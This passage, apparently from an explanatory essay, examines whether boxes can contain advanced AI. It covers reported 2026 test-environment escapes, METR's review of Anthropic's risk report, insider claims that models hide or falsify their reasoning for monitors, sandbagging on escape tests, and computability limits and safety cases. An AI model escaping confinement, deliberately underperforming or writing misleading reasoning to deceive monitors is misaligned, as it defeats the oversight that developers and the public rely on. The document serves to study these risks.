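千龙网 reports that Anthropic also found escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. In three runs, models got out of misconfigured test environments and reached real outside systems. Two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them.

Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that did a million runs a year would expect about 21 escapes. To have less than a 1% chance of any escape that year, it would need a rate below one in 100 million, which is about 2,000 times lower. The true rate surely varies a lot from one test to another. A better set-up might remove most of the risk at once, but a more capable model could increase the risk.

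None of these escapes led to a catastrophe, but the barriers may not be the reason. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models' goals, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

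Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is cautious about the company's safeguards. It rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing.

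The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker as the models improve, and it fails completely for a superintelligence. Safety would then have to come entirely from the barriers and the models' goals.

Some people who work with the newest models doubt that the barriers would hold. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that recent advances had made unreleased models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

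Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority of two large companies. The details of the internal tests aren't public. Developers have often caught misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people watching. If this becomes common, the monitoring that quickly caught the September escape could miss a later one.

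### Fixable or not

One can reasonably argue that the 2026 failures were ordinary engineering mistakes. The tests in July ran with reduced safeguards. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that one connection OpenAI had left open to its sandboxed agents was entirely unnecessary. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned after earlier tests in which models escaped and attempted real damage. Someone at the company saw part of the problem in May. A more careful developer might have prevented the break-in with existing methods.

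OpenAI then stopped training, isolated the model mainly responsible and rebuilt its defences. Removing a connection is also a better repair than blocking one more misuse of it, because builders no longer have to foresee every misuse. Defenders can also use AI systems to look for gaps before anyone relies on the barriers. Cotra's argument is about hardening alone, and a developer that did all this while also improving its models' motives would not be in the losing battle she describes.

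But people would also have to build and run a box for a superintelligence, probably in companies much like these. One of the best-funded developers in the world had been warned and still wasn't managed well enough to prevent the break-in. Outsiders also know only about failures that a company has noticed and disclosed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that the public heard nothing from OpenAI until late July, and that the August investigation showed the events to be much worse than the company's first announcements implied.

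The recoveries are also weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI could investigate for weeks because the agents did not copy themselves beyond its reach or try to disable the people who would stop them. They were trying to pass a test, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. A superintelligence with more ambitious goals might escape unnoticed, and there might be nobody able to rebuild the defences afterwards. The events of 2026 therefore give some reason to think that developers can catch and correct systems at about this level, but very little reason to think that barriers built the same way would hold something far more capable.

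### Why boxes get connected

A completely isolated AI can answer questions, but companies increasingly sell agents, and an agent needs access to whatever it works on. One that repairs software has to read the customer's code, run it and install the programs the code depends on. If a repair takes 200 steps and a person spends a minute checking each one before passing it through the barrier, the repair takes more than three hours of that person's time, and the customer might do better to hire a programmer. With a direct connection, the agent might finish in a few minutes.

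Developers have the same incentive in their own research. The connection that Keirstead thought unnecessary existed so that models could install software. OpenAI expected its tighter test environment to slow its research while it fixed the flaws. A company with a model better than anything on the market also wants to use it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff use Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, "heavily" for coding, for work as an agent and for producing data.

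Some people inside the companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but it wouldn't confine them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model that writes code for its developer is connected to that developer's systems, and might work on the software meant to contain its successors.

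Financial incentives add to this pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. That week OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although it had judged the model's hacking abilities to be at a critical level. It limited the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic was updating its models after complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals.

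A company that kept its AI isolated would also have to compete with companies selling connected ones. A researcher named Marks told Fortune that companies keep building despite their employees' worries because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In late February 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over safety limits. The department was not left without a supplier, because OpenAI announced a deal within hours to supply the department's classified networks.

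OpenAI's three stages fit this pattern. Isolation is strictest during research, and a model that passes its reviews is released to staff and then to the public, with more access at each stage. This is sensible if the reviews are good, but it makes the box a place to test a model before connecting it. Even a box that held perfectly during testing would not protect anyone from what a misaligned AI did after it passed.

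### Old boxes and new models

Developers could test Cotra's prediction by keeping old sandboxes and testing newer models against them. Suppose a company builds a sandbox this year, has its best model attack it for a month, repairs every gap the model finds, and keeps an exact copy. A year later, it tells a much more capable model to escape from the copy. If the new model finds several gaps that the old one missed, barriers that pass a test today will probably fail against next year's system. If it finds none, and this result repeats over four or five generations, that would be real evidence that good barriers can stay ahead of the systems inside them.

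A company could also estimate how many gaps its searches have missed. Suppose two teams attack the same box separately, one finding 20 gaps and the other 15, with 10 in both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all the gaps, so the total would be about 30. The two teams together found 25, so about five would be left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch.

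The estimate is probably too low, because some gaps are hard for everyone to find, and both teams will tend to miss the same ones. It also leaves out gaps that only a more intelligent system would see. The program that built a radio found a channel that no list of known channels would have included. Attacks by later, more capable models would therefore be more informative than more attacks by the same model.

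The tests would also have to measure detection. The company could secretly leave a few gaps open and record how often its monitors noticed a model using one, how long they took, and whether the halt worked. The tests should include models trained to conceal their reasoning. Some should last for months, since OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had not caught.

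Outsiders would need to see the results, including the failures. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other organisations will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. METR's earlier review of Anthropic relied on a document that Anthropic wrote, so direct access could be a considerable improvement. This access would help most if the assessors could choose their own tests and publish the results without the company's permission.

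A model might also deliberately fail to escape, which would make the box look stronger than it was. Anthropic's report lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Developers could reduce this problem by training some copies to break out and rewarding them for every success, though they would have to rely on the existing barriers during the training.

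A good record over several generations would justify using strong barriers around the next, slightly more capable system, but would justify much less confidence about a system far more capable than any tested. If each new generation kept escaping from boxes that had held the last one, that pattern alone would count against the whole approach, because developers would have no reason to expect the next box to hold a superintelligence.

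## Whether containment could be proved safe

A box that has held many generations of AI might still fail to hold the next. A mathematical proof would be more reassuring than a record of tests, because it could cover every attempt an AI might make, including those nobody has thought of. In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no general method could provide such a guarantee. Newspapers covered the argument when a journal published it as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). The mathematics is correct, but it shows much less than the title suggests.

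### Programs that never stop

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number until it gets a negative result never will. Others are much harder to judge. One, adapted from an example in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It gets past 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5). Goldbach's conjecture is that no such exception exists, which would mean the program runs forever. Nobody knew of an exception below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

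The halting problem is to write one program, a predictor, that can always correctly determine whether any given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that runs the predictor on Contrary's own code. Contrary would then run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

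### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues define a similar task, the harming problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. A program that solved this problem could check everything an AI was about to run, block whatever was harmful and allow the rest.

Nobody can build a perfect harm-checker, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The Goldbach program has no effect on the outside world. If we add a second step that harms someone and begins only when the Goldbach search finishes, the combined program is harmful if the search stops and harmless if it runs forever. A perfect harm-checker would therefore have to determine whether the search stops. The same construction works with any program in place of the Goldbach search, so the checker could determine whether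 any program stops.

This proof doesn't depend on intelligence. The combined program could be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle this.

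They also use "containable" in an unusually strict sense. A superintelligence is containable only if people can stop it from acting whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't. A sealed box that nobody ever opened would fail this test because it would block harmless actions too. The theorem is about sorting harmful programs from harmless ones in advance. It doesn't show that an AI could break out of any particular box.

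### One checker for every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to check only the program they have built, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to verify, and researchers have verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

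One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple imaginary computer that writes as many marks as possible, for its size, before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, researchers believed that about 40 machines of one small size, with five internal states, would run forever, but they couldn't yet prove it. An online collaboration settled the last of these cases in 2024, which solved the problem for that size, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

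Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input, so checking it would mean checking arbitrary programs. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that useful problems aren't arbitrary. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also work through any program by hand, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

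Developers could also prove properties of the box instead of the AI. Suppose a short program sits between the AI and its operators and passes on a single yes or no each day. Someone could prove that the program never passes on anything else, whatever the AI sends. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the program is small and written to be checked. But the proof would not show that the operators could safely act on the answer.

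### Rejecting whatever is doubtful

A checker can be safe to use without being right about every program if it approves only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest. The Linux operating system uses such a checker on small programs that run in its core.

Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker must reject some harmless programs. One example is a program that opens a safe if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so it never opens the safe and is therefore harmless. Rejecting it loses nothing useful, but a cautious checker may reject useful programs as well. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny machines, a very crude check approved 72% of the harmless machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five. A better check would have approved more of them. For a superintelligence, though, the checker might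 have to reject nearly everything people wanted the AI to do.

Another option is to monitor the program as it runs and block any harmful action it attempts, which doesn't require predicting what it will do. This works only if the monitor can recognise harm in time to stop it. It would not catch a question-answering AI's recommendation of a drug whose fatal side effects appeared thirty years later.

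### Computers with limits

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it receives no input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, someone could run it until it stopped, did harm or began to repeat itself. But even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that, on some programs, a checker that is always right must take roughly as long as going through all the possible states.

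Today's language models avoid part of the halting problem. A typical model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so it always stops if developers limit the number of words. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build AIs that are certain to stop, and should guarantee good behaviour through the design instead of trying to establish it afterwards. But an AI can do a lot of harm before it stops. Testing a model on every possible 1,000-word prompt from a 50,000-word vocabulary would take about 10^4,699 tests. A proof could cover all those prompts at once, but only if researchers understood the model far better than they do now.

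An AI that rewrites itself is harder to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. But that check doesn't cover whatever the system turns itself into next, and no general method can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will remain safe. CSER's reply applies here too, since developers could build a particular AI that accepted a change only if it came with a proof that the AI would stay safe. Such an AI would have to reject safe improvements that nobody could prove safe, so it might fall behind a less careful rival.

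The theorem gives no probability of failure. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate when they judge whether a machine is harmful. One in a trillion would fit that description, and most people would accept it.

Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often the difficulty arises by generating 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose behaviour could be established. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Every checker that did not run the program for the full time allowed was wrong about the program written against it. A misaligned superintelligence that knew how its checker worked would resemble these programs more than the random ones.

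### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, yet he says that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also accepts that, in theory, developers could design a particular AI to be safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on this possibility. He says that humans would be "toast" if they had to control a highly intelligent machine that someone handed to them, but that fortunately they get to design it.

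Yampolskiy doubts that the designers will be people who care about safety. In 2020 he compared the roughly 10,000 people at a leading machine learning conference with the 100 or so who might attend its safety workshop. Even if those 100 were ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimated, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. His estimate assumes that anyone at the conference could build it, with odds that depend only on productivity, whereas a few companies now build the strongest models, and they employ safety researchers. But he has a point about the design, because developers train these models instead of writing them line by line, and they don't train them to be easy to verify. The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a trained model, since it is still one particular program, but verifying one is much harder than verifying software that engineers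 wrote to be checked.

Yampolskiy also makes the wider claim that people can't fully control an advanced AI by any method. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A completely obedient car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more judgement might guess what the passenger needs and drive to the next rest stop. At the other extreme, the car takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy argues that people give up safety with the completely obedient car and control with the car that acts without orders, and that any compromise between them guarantees neither.

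His proof that a car can't always be obedient uses the order "Disobey!", which the car can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but failing to follow a paradoxical order doesn't make a car dangerous. The tradeoff between safety and control is a more serious problem, but it only rules out having both perfectly, and people might be satisfied with a good deal of each.

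Yampolskiy also compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it that way for a century or more while it changed itself. Nobody has done anything like this. But aircraft fly safely with imperfect software because most bugs don't cause crashes. Bugs are more worrying if the AI is hostile, since it would search for ones that could set it free.

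### When a proof is about the wrong thing

In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't demanding proof that superintelligence would be safe. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They object to building superintelligence because they think the danger is extreme, and they compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff.

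They also doubt how much a proof would be worth, because it would be about a model of the world that might be wrong. For example, engineers might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain piece of memory. On some real chips, activity in neighbouring memory can change it anyway, which is called rowhammer. The proof may contain no mistakes, but it describes an ideal chip. Similarly, a proof that an AI's only channel was a text terminal would assume that its authors knew about every other channel. A proof that an AI would never cause harm would also need a precise definition of harm. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that one particular instruction harms humans.

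A proof can still be useful if people remember what it assumes. If engineers have proved that the software around an AI has no flaws of a certain kind, they can spend their time looking for weaknesses in the hardware and in their own procedures.

### Safety cases

Engineers who can't prove that a system is safe often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI added them when it overhauled its framework in 2026.

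A safety case usually divides a large claim into smaller ones and supports each with reasoning and evidence, such as tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and studies of how a model works inside. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a system is safe outright, claims that it is safe under certain constraints, and claims based on its capabilities. Nobody could claim that a superintelligence was too weak to do much harm, so a case for confining one would have to show that the constraints were enough.

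Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as something to write after a model is finished. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument that they are safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what a company already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues also argue that a company's organisation matters more as its systems become more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had several chances to prevent, supports their argument.

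### A safety case for a superintelligence

Suppose developers wanted to show that a confined superintelligence had less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which would keep the risk over a century to about 1%. They would need a complete account of how the AI could affect the world, including through people who acted on its answers. The circuit that became a radio shows that such accounts can have gaps. They would also need evidence that the barriers would hold against an AI more capable than any that had attacked them before, and that no single weakness could defeat them all. Finally, they would have to show that the AI's owners would keep it confined even when they could make a fortune by releasing it, and that all of this would remain true as the staff, the hardware and the AI changed.

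Testing alone could not show that the risk was this low. As with the gatekeeper games, developers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each trial would mean running an independent box for a year. The boxes would have to contain superintelligences that were trying to get out, so the experiment would be extremely dangerous. If developers used weaker AIs instead, they would need some other reason to think that the results applied to a stronger one. The most useful reason would probably be that they understood the AI's internal workings well enough to tell what it wanted, but then they would be relying on its goals as well as on the box.

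The argument could also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, ten times the target, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. More evidence for the one-in-a-million figure would hardly help. Independent reviewers might, especially if they were free to publish what they found. But to meet the target, they would have to reduce the chance of a serious mistake to about one in a thousand, in an argument about a kind of system that nobody had ever operated.
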